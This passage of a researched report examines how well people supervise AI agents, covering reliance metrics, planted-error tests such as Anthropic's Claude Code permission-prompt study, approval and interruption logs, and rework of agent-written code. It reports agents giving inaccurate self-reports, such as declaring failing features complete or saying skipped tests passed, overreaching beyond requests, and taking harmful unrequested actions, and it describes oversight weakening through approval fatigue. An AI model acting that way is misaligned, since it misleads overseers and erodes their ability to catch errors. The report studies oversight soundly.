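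Separate scores for AI reliance and self-reliance are useful because the two often move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to important features, and lowered self-reliance compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a combined score can mislead. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people did not get better at overriding wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The explanations made people more inclined to follow advice in general, which is enough to raise a combined score when the system is usually right.

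Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that counting right and wrong acceptances mixes up two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or follow it about the right amount but on the wrong occasions. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and measure each problem by the resulting loss in payoff.

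Suppose Ana, a clerk, disagrees with the agent about the tax code on 100 invoices. The agent is right on 60 and Ana on 40, and a close reading of each invoice would show who is right. Always following the agent would give 60 correct codes, which is the baseline. An ideal decision-maker would get all 100, so combining Ana's and the agent's judgments could add up to 40 correct codes.

Ana follows the agent on 70 invoices, including 48 of the 60 where it is right. With 18 correct codes of her own, she gets 66 right. If she had chosen the best 70 invoices on which to follow the agent, she would have got 90 right. She loses 10 correct codes by relying on the agent too much, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, and 24 by relying on it for the wrong invoices, which they call *discrimination loss*. These losses are 25% and 60% of the possible gain.

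Her colleague Ben follows the agent in exactly 60 of the same 100 disagreements, the ideal number, but picks the invoices at random. His reliance loss is zero, and an operator who judged him by his override rate would think he was doing perfectly, yet he can expect only 52 correct codes, fewer than if he had always followed the agent.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore not have helped much, and participants instead needed information about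 where it tends to fail.

In another experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could barely improve on always following it. In such a case, a human supervisor's poor performance means less, and the operator might reasonably ask what the supervisor adds.

The method's weak point is the ideal decision-maker, because researchers have to estimate what such a person could have known. When every case involves a different text, the estimate can fit chance patterns in the data and set the standard too high. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate, but a firm with a few hundred invoices would struggle to run the same check.

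### What later work has changed

Researchers have not settled on either measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a scheme that also counts cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, because advice that confirms a right answer can still lead someone to abandon it. The most common metric was still the accuracy of the final decision, which does not show whether the person relied on the AI appropriately.

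These experiments are of limited use to operators because novices took part in 20 of the 22, and 20 asked people to decide before they saw the advice. A clerk who supervises an agent normally sees finished work without having first reached an answer. An operator could ask the clerk to code a sample of invoices before looking at the agent's codes. But Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that committing to an answer first makes people less likely to over-rely on AI. The sample would therefore probably overstate how well the clerk ordinarily reviews the agent's work.

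Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a measure that needs no first answer. They add up the rewards a team would have earned by following the best opinion each time and subtract what it actually earned. This lets a fraudulent payment count for more than a wrong tax code. But the measure can be calculated only after the outcomes are known, and its single total combines the two kinds of loss that Guo and colleagues separated.

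Other experiments suggest that reliance depends on the pattern of an AI's errors. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with help from two models, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many dengue cases. People had more trouble matching their reliance to the biased model's performance, but got better at it over time with the balanced model. If this carries over to agents, a catch rate measured before a model update may no longer hold afterward, even if the overall error rate stays the same.

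Asking people how much they trust the system can't replace these tests. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 British adults 15 AI assessments of skin lesions each and compared their ratings with the AI's actual performance. The ratings did not become better calibrated as people saw more cases. The set of 15 cases each participant happened to see explained far more of the variation than what the researchers had told them about the AI beforehand. Participants also struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy.

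### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest planted-error test of people supervising a coding agent. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts that Claude Code shows before it runs a command, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The contrast with plans fits Anthropic's account of approval fatigue, since the same users evidently do object to some things. But plans are easier to read than commands and depend more on taste, so people would probably reject more plans even if they read both with equal care. Most commands are also harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. We therefore can't tell from the 97% approval rate alone whether users are reviewing commands carefully or approving them unread.

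The approval rate also leaves out commands that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run this way, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The substitution changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

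Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The setting probably affected these figures. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and some may have assumed, correctly, that a test environment was safe. Developers working on their company's live systems might look harder. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was obvious. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check.

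The decline over a session is plausible, but fatigue may not fully explain it. Unless the vendor randomised the timing, testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, perhaps because they worked faster and read less. The published figures also omit how often testers rejected harmless commands at each stage, so it is unclear whether testers became worse at recognising danger or just more inclined to approve commands.

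Indirect evidence from real use confirms that errors also get past users who are not paid testers. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade them for harm. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Flagged sessions are not typical, so this figure cannot be used to estimate how often errors get past users in general.

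Dividing the 3% rejection rate by the 13.6% catch rate would not give a reliable estimate of how often Claude makes errors. The result, 22%, assumes that every rejection was justified, and it is not believable for dangerous commands. Users reject commands for many reasons, and the test covered only one kind of error. The formula also needs p, the share of rejections that were justified, and measuring it would take an audit of real rejections.

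### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have run planted-error tests for more than two decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. The US aviation authority introduced the system in late 1999 but switched it off right after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it feared delays and panic, according to *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was bringing it back in 2003 with many more images.

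A screener's hit rate is the share of planted threats they detect. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an exam before they go back to work. Hit rates are usually about 80% to 90%.

Some of that success may come from images that look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 threat images from one European airport. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The hit rate at that airport was 88%. Even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they must also have caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so the unrealistic images raised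 the hit rate by six points at most.

A realistic picture may still be an easy test, because nobody has tried to hide the object from the screener. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95%, which is too far from an 88% hit rate to come from the same kind of test. US authorities also run covert tests in which people carry prohibited objects through checkpoints. Screeners missed 13% of the objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. In the late 1990s the testers began to imitate more closely what a terrorist might do, and GAO reports that detection got even worse. For an AI agent, a planted error that is similarly easy to spot would be an invoice for ten times the usual amount. A language model's errors tend to look like correct work, so a test needs to include some that do.

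The results can also be difficult to collect. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that airports sent in incomplete threat-image data every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. It also reported that the pass rates recorded in one covert programme were probably higher than screeners' real performance. After analysing its threat-image data in 2017, the TSA concluded that the images helped keep screeners vigilant but did not provide the information it needed to design training.

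That vigilance complicates the measurement, because people miss targets more often when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30% or 40% just because the target appeared less often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which miss rates quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Earlier research attributes this mainly to people using a stricter criterion for reporting a target as they come to expect that nothing is there.

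Supervision may therefore get worse as the agent improves. Suppose the error rate of the dentist's agent falls from 4% to 1%. If the clerk, who now rarely sees an error, catches 60% of them instead of 90%, missed errors remain at 0.4% of actions. But the intervention rate falls from 4.8% to about 1.8%, so the dentist will naturally think things have improved.

Planted errors can counteract this, because they make errors less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers scattered extra displays with a T among the ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Further experiments suggested that this happened more because Ts seemed more frequent than because the extra displays came with feedback.

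An operator who plants errors for a month and then stops will thus probably overestimate the catch rate for later months. Planting them permanently, as airports do, avoids this because the clerk always works under test conditions. But in Becker and colleagues' experiments, detection improved only for targets that closely resembled the planted ones. A clerk who regularly meets planted changes of bank details may get better at spotting those without getting better at spotting wrong tax codes. Other methods can also improve detection. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

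### How many planted errors are enough

A perfect score on a small test can be luck. Suppose a clerk catches all 60 errors that an operator plants. A clerk who misses 5% of errors on average would have a 0.95⁶⁰ chance of doing that, or about 4.6%. By the usual 95% standard, then, the perfect score only rules out miss rates above about 5%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 catches in a row.

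Uncertainty in the catch rate carries over into the estimated error rate. If the builder's clerk catches 18 of 60 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 42%. Even if I and p were known exactly, the agent's error rate could then be from 7% to 15%.

A small firm that processes 40 invoices a month and plants two errors in each monthly batch would need two and a half years to run sixty tests, and the vendor will have replaced the model several times by then. Large operators can pool results from many clerks, as Anthropic did with its testers, but the average may not fit any particular clerk.

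A firm can check its estimate by having a second person review a random sample of the actions the clerk let pass. If the formula is right, about 7% of the builder's passed actions will be wrong, or roughly 15 in a sample of 200. If the reviewer finds 30, the planted errors were probably too easy to catch. The same check would show very little at the dentist's, where a sample of 200 would contain one error on average and often none.

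## Approvals, interruptions and questions in records of deployed agents

Few operators can run enough planted-error tests to measure a catch rate precisely, but many have logs of when people approved an agent's actions, interrupted it or answered its questions. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an analysis of millions of interactions with its models. Such records show what people did, but often not why, and researchers disagree about whether they show good supervision.

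### What changes with experience

Anthropic used two sources. One was 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers of its public API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models. The other was whole sessions from Claude Code, but this is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software work. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude classify them and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

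Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt, but someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt when it goes wrong. Some of the change may also come from Claude Code's default setting, which asked for approval of every action. People who disliked it may have taken a while to switch it off.

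The curves may also reflect differences between light and heavy users. The approval and interruption figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run.

Longer turns alone could also produce a rise in interruptions like the one Anthropic found. If a user has a 0.5% chance of interrupting at each action, the chance of an interruption is 4.9% in a turn of ten actions and 9.5% in a turn of twenty. There is some evidence that turns lengthen with skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that one prompt typically set off five actions when the user seemed a novice at the task and twelve when the user seemed an expert. Expertise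 at a task is different from experience with the tool, but an operator that compares new and experienced users should still calculate interruptions per action as well as per turn.

### Fewer interventions and more success

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 from August to December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

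When staff intervene less often, the agent may have improved, but staff may also have given it easier work or stopped paying attention. A higher success rate may only mean that staff are rescuing the agent more often. If interventions fall while success rises, inattention and rescues are less likely explanations, because inattentive staff would let more errors through, which should lower success, and more rescues would mean more interventions.

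Data from the preceding months suggest that easier work is also an unlikely explanation. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) compared internal sessions from February and August 2025. Human turns fell from an average of 6.2 to 4.1 per session, although estimated task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Human turns include ordinary instructions, so they are only a rough guide to interventions.

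The pairing has two weaknesses. First, the success figure covers only the hardest of four task categories, whereas the intervention figure is an average per session. Second, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded. If a user misses an error, the session may contain no complaint and look like a success, so inattention could both reduce interventions and raise apparent success. An operator can guard against this by using outcomes that emerge later, such as whether a supplier disputes a payment.

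### When the agent stops to ask

Agents also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and its own stops increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features such as Plan Mode may also affect how often it stops.

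In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude's most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%) and to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for passwords or other access (12%), and getting approval before acting (11%). An agent that asks for a missing password may be sure of what to do, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent recognises uncertainty.

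Questions can also replace interventions. Suppose a batch of invoices contains ten ambiguous supplier names. One agent guesses and gets four wrong, so the clerk intervenes four times. Another asks about each name and needs no interventions. The second agent has the better intervention rate but has disturbed the clerk more often. An operator needs to count questions separately and check whether the answers changed what the agent did.

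Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers when they wanted agents to check in. Developers chose "before changes to critical or security-sensitive code" (65%) and "when instructions were ambiguous" (57%) among their most popular answers. Those who said they intervened because agents misunderstood tasks were more likely than others to want questions about ambiguous instructions (66% against 40%). Well-placed questions might prevent some interruptions, though a survey cannot show that they would.

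### Why people interrupt

A user may interrupt an agent because it is doing the wrong task. In one session that Baumann and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent to update a README, the text file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

But people also interrupt agents that are doing well. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their cause, and the most common reasons were these:

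| Reason for interrupting | Share | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | The agent erred, or the instructions left something out |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | A problem with the agent or the product |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No sign of trouble |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | No sign of trouble |
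| To change the requirements | 5% | The user's plans changed |

The last three reasons make up 19% of interruptions. If that share held among experienced users, excluding them would lower the interruption rate for those users from 9% of turns to about 7%. Even the largest category is ambiguous, because the missing context may be something the user forgot to mention.

The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey mostly described problems. They most often said they intervened because an agent had misread the task or was going the wrong way (65%), had taken a mistaken or needlessly complicated approach (54%), or had made changes nobody requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. People may remember these problems better than the times they simply took over, so a survey probably understates how often harmless interruptions happen. Both sources suggest that people usually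 intervene to get the work right rather than to prevent disaster.

### Why harder tasks raise the rate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge the outcomes and measured difficulty by the estimated time a human would need.

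These tasks succeeded, and the interventions may have helped. Counting tasks with "at least one" intervention also doesn't distinguish a single hint from ten corrections. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, but that agents still need considerable human steering, especially on more complex tasks.

Longer tasks would need more interventions even if the agent and the supervisor worked equally well on all of them. Suppose the agent has a 12% chance of needing help for each hour the work would take a human. A half-hour task has a 6% chance of at least one intervention, and a six-hour task has a 54% chance. Hard tasks probably also involve more decisions that depend on what the user wants, which the agent couldn't settle alone however skilled it was.

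An overall rate can therefore rise while the relationship improves. Suppose a firm gives its agent two kinds of job, matching single invoices and reconciling a supplier's whole account:

| | Invoices | Needing intervention | Accounts | Needing intervention | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 12 (60%) | 20% |
| June | 40 | 2 (5%) | 60 | 30 (50%) | 32% |

The agent needs help less often with both kinds of job in June, but the overall rate at which it needs help has risen by 12 percentage points because the clerk now trusts it with more of the hard jobs. A manager who looked only at the overall rate might withdraw work that the agent was getting better at.

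Operators should compare approvals, interruptions and questions across similar sessions. In its study of expertise, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, in the same month, from people in the same broad occupational group. An operator could match sessions on fewer factors, but would need at least the type of task, its difficulty and the model version. Operators should also track abandoned work, because someone who gives up early may intervene very little. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19%, while other groups abandoned 5% to 7%.

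The results also depend on how involvement is defined. On Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, however, interruptions became more common as tasks got harder. Both findings can be true because involvement includes step-by-step approval, which becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. Both API figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

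### Active monitoring or eroding attention

Few people in this debate defend step-by-step approval, and the disagreement is about what should replace it. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely, and the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's later test supports their view.

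Anthropic infers that experienced users move to active monitoring, where they let the agent run and step in when it matters, perhaps with a better sense of when that is. Its main evidence is that interruptions rise alongside automatic approval. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to test and review, so the same change may be slower in other fields.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. They start from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. People who delegate a task stop gathering evidence and working through problems themselves. They lose track of what the system is doing, yet must be ready to intervene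 at the few moments that matter. Some Anthropic staff share this worry, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision" in its 2025 study, because supervising Claude takes coding skills that may fade through relying on it. Other employees thought they could recover those skills if needed.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise partway through a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Some of their evidence is also indirect, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

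They propose several warning signs that an operator could look for:

- Review time falls while approval rates stay the same, or does not grow as the agent's work becomes more complex.
- The supervisor disagrees with the agent less often over time, or as tasks get harder.
- The supervisor no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise.
- The supervisor misses planted errors.
- The agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as the supervisor shows more signs of fatigue.

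A clerk who spends 40 seconds each on a three-line invoice and a 60-line one would show the first sign. This sign has some experimental support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But finding and fixing a defect takes time, so the gap does not show how much longer they spent looking.

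Activity is a less reliable sign than time. In the same experiment, people who dealt with the defect spent a larger share of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting inactivity as inattention could therefore give the best supervisors lower scores. The second warning sign, a fall in disagreement, is also ambiguous, because people should disagree with an agent less as it improves. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance.

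Mitchell and colleagues' most original argument is that weak supervision can feed back into training. Developers often treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well. Suppose a tired clerk quickly approves confident one-line summaries but hesitates over honest lists of doubts. If the vendor trains on those approvals, the agent will learn to write confident summaries, even if nobody intends this. Those summaries give the clerk less to check, so the next round of approvals will be even weaker evidence that the agent did well. The researchers describe this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed agent. It would depend on how much a vendor relies on approvals. They recommend auditing approvals against independent measures of oversight before training on them.

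### Evidence that could decide between them

Existing studies have not settled the dispute. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over a similar period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

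Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, arguing that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, the number of comments depends on the faults reviewers find as well as their effort, so better code would receive fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved. Review times are also hard to interpret. In their data, the median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of longer queues rather than closer reading.

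In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits Anthropic's account. But developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Wu and colleagues leave for later research whether the developers who watch most closely are the ones who skim approval requests.

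Dissanayake and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether experience with agents sharpens people's instincts or erodes their abilities, because they knew where the defects were. Programming skill predicted who dealt with the defects, with success rates of 17% among beginners, 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones, but self-reported experience with agents did not. With only 36 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

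A third possible explanation for falling interventions is that supervisors find the work repetitive and doubt that their feedback makes any difference, even if their attention and skill are intact. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors had both complaints, and they had some reason to doubt their influence, since the team used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

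A decisive study would follow the same people for months, on comparable tasks and with the same version of the agent. The researchers would plant errors both in approval requests and in the work that people let run, and record whether people interrupted and how soon. As people gain experience, the share of errors they catch should hold steady or rise if Anthropic is right, and fall if Mitchell and colleagues are right. Having the same people look for similar errors in a quiet session, with no other work, would help separate attention from skill. Those who found the errors there but missed them at work would probably have a problem with attention or workload, while those who missed them in both places may have lost the skill.

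The researchers would also need to randomly assign some people to keep doing part of the work without the agent. Otherwise a falling catch rate might reflect a change in the job rather than an effect of using agents. They would also have to record each person's settings, because sessions with no manual approvals may differ in whether anything checks the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode in which an automated classifier checks each action for potentially destructive effects before it runs. Some developers instead bypass permission checks altogether.

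## Corrections and rework in coding agents' output

Logs of approvals and interruptions cover the time when an agent is working, but some of the harm from a poor working relationship comes later, when someone has to fix or discard the result. The best evidence on this later harm is from programming, because developers save their work in *commits*, dated batches of changes to a project's files. Researchers can therefore check how much of an agent's code a developer kept.

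### From the agent's draft to the commit

Baumann and colleagues collect the SWE-chat dataset from developers who have installed Entire, an open-source tool that records coding sessions and links them to commits. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. To measure rework, they replay the agent's edits in order, mark the lines it wrote, and compare its last version with the code the developer committed. Each marked line either survives or disappears because the agent overwrote it or the developer overwrote or deleted it.

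Coding efficiency counts every line the agent wrote, while the code survival rate leaves out lines the agent itself replaced. The survival rate therefore depends on whether developers remove unwanted code themselves or tell the agent to do it.

Suppose an agent writes 200 lines but replaces 20 of them itself, which leaves 180. The developer rewrites 6 of these, deletes 54 and commits the other 120. Coding efficiency is 120/200, or 60%, and the survival rate is 120/180, or 67%. If the developer had told the agent to remove the 54 unwanted lines, its final version would have had 126 lines. The survival rate would then be 95%, even though the agent's first draft was just as bad. Efficiency would still be 60%, so it is the safer measure for an operator when some developers edit the code themselves and others ask the agent to.

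In the September release, efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. Developers deleted 29.8% of the lines agents wrote but overwrote only about 3%, while agents replaced about 8% themselves. Developers evidently tend to delete unwanted code rather than fix it by hand. Some of the deleted code may have served a purpose, such as a temporary script to test an idea, but little of it reappeared in another form. The researchers checked 100 deletions and found no trace of 92 in the commit.

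These percentages cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to committed lines. They also exclude developers who gave up, because a session's log never reaches the public project if the developer abandons the agent's output entirely. Baumann and colleagues illustrate the possible effect of such missing sessions on another measure, a language model's rating of each session's success. The average rating is 73.2 out of 100, but it would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had gone unrecorded and scored zero.

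In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the data, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in 4.5%, slightly below the range in Anthropic's own data. The pushback figure is approximate because a small language model assigned the labels, and its yes-or-no answers matched human experts' in only 79% of test cases.

### Better code or less scrutiny

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Efficiency was 65.0% in these sessions and 55.9% in those where the agent and the developer both contributed code. The survival rates were 69.9% and 62.6%, respectively. The researchers say they can't tell whether the agents wrote better code in the vibe-coding sessions or the developers looked at it less closely.

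Their security data suggest that developers kept more vibe-coded lines at least partly because they scrutinized them less. They ran an automated scanner on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for joint work and 0.12 for code that humans wrote alone. If developers had kept more vibe-coded lines because the lines were better, one would expect fewer of these problems. But the projects and tasks may also have differed, and a single rule about one kind of configuration file produced a third of the scanner's findings.

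The pushback data seem to conflict with this, because users pushed back at about the same rate whether they were vibe coding or not. But people can object to what a program does without reading its code. A developer who reports that a page still crashes is checking the page and would probably not notice an insecure database query behind it.

Code with a high survival rate can still be slow and expensive to produce. Vibe coding took a median of 10.7 minutes and $2.71 in model fees per 100 committed lines, while joint work took 5.5 minutes and $0.92. An operator that judged agents by the share of code kept would favour vibe coding, even though it was slower and more expensive.

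### Why the rise since April is hard to interpret

Coding efficiency in SWE-chat rose from 44.3% in the first release, in April 2026, to 59.4% by September. Better models may well have contributed, but the two releases also cover different mixes of users, agents and projects. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 68.8% as users of other agents joined.

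Vibe coding also grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months, which would raise overall efficiency even if no agent had improved. This shift cannot explain the whole rise of 15.1 percentage points, because moving every session from joint work to vibe coding would add 9.1 points at September's rates.

Pushback did not fall along with the waste. Tang and colleagues, citing the April release, report pushback in 41% of turns, compared with 45.7% in September, and Baumann and colleagues describe the rate as fairly stable throughout the period. If agents had simply become better at giving users what they wanted, pushback should have declined. A fairer test would follow developers who appear in both releases and compare similar tasks on the same projects.

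### After the code is merged

Code that a developer commits may still need repair days later, so survival into a commit is only an early sign of quality. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed code for at least five months after projects had accepted it. They compared 648,959 lines that agents and humans had contributed to the same 215 open-source projects through pull requests, which are batches of proposed changes. An industry report had raised the worry that AI-written code is disposable, with developers accepting it quickly and soon having to replace it.

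Rahman and colleagues found no sign that developers change agents' lines more often than human lines. When every pull request counted equally, the rate of change was 17% lower for agents' lines. When every line counted equally, there was no significant difference. They show why this choice matters with an invented project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. Developers have then changed 91% of the lines, but only 1% of the pull requests had any lines changed.

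Some studies have found that agents' code lasts longer than human code, others that it lasts about as long, and others that it doesn't last as long. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether choices of method could explain the disagreement. They ran 88 analyses that varied nine choices, such as how to track a line that moves and whether a renamed variable counts as a change. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, these choices changed how large the difference between agents' and human code was, but almost never which lasted longer.

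For Devin, an agent designed to work autonomously, the result depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit often changes many lines at once, and when the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses still showed a difference. An operator that tracks how long code survives should therefore choose its method in advance and keep to it, and should be wary of comparing its figure with a published one.

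Later changes to agents' code can be improvements rather than repairs. Rahman and colleagues classified 38.3% of the changes as improvements or new features and 35.6% as bug fixes, and the split was similar for human code. People may change good code because they use it and want it to do more.

### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects to find out what went wrong, which cannot be learned from counting deleted lines. A language model read each session and wrote a report on every breakdown it found, with quotations as evidence. It could include only breakdowns that had led the developer to object or correct the agent.

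The first pass was unreliable. The model often flagged agent behaviour that the developer had not complained about, or reported that the agent had skipped a step it might have carried out outside the log. A second pass checked each report against its quotations and kept 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts then reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. Because nearly half the initial reports failed the second pass, an operator that uses a model to search its logs for problems will probably need a similar check.

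| Type of breakdown | Share of breakdowns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | 38.33% | The agent ignores a request to reuse an existing to-do list |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | Asked for pagination, the agent builds a page that scrolls forever |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | The agent declares a feature complete, and it fails at once |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | The agent adds a test that expects the wrong year |
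| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | The agent blames old settings for errors in the current code |
| Overreach | 10.20% | Asked why a slide is landscape, the agent changes the layout |
| Faulty command | 2.87% | The agent uses a command that the system does not support |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of breakdowns have more than one label. For instance, an agent might skip a required test and then report that it passed.

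Violated constraints are the largest category of breakdown, so compliance matters to developers. But 62% of breakdowns involved no violated constraint, and a perfect check of the developer's explicit instructions would have missed them. A formal compliance check would probably miss more, because many of the constraints were small preferences that no operator would put on a checklist, such as a request to stop asking for confirmation. A check for serious damage would miss even more, since the model labeled 90.50% of breakdowns as causing only lost effort and trust, and 11 of the 16,118 as causing damage that was hard to reverse.

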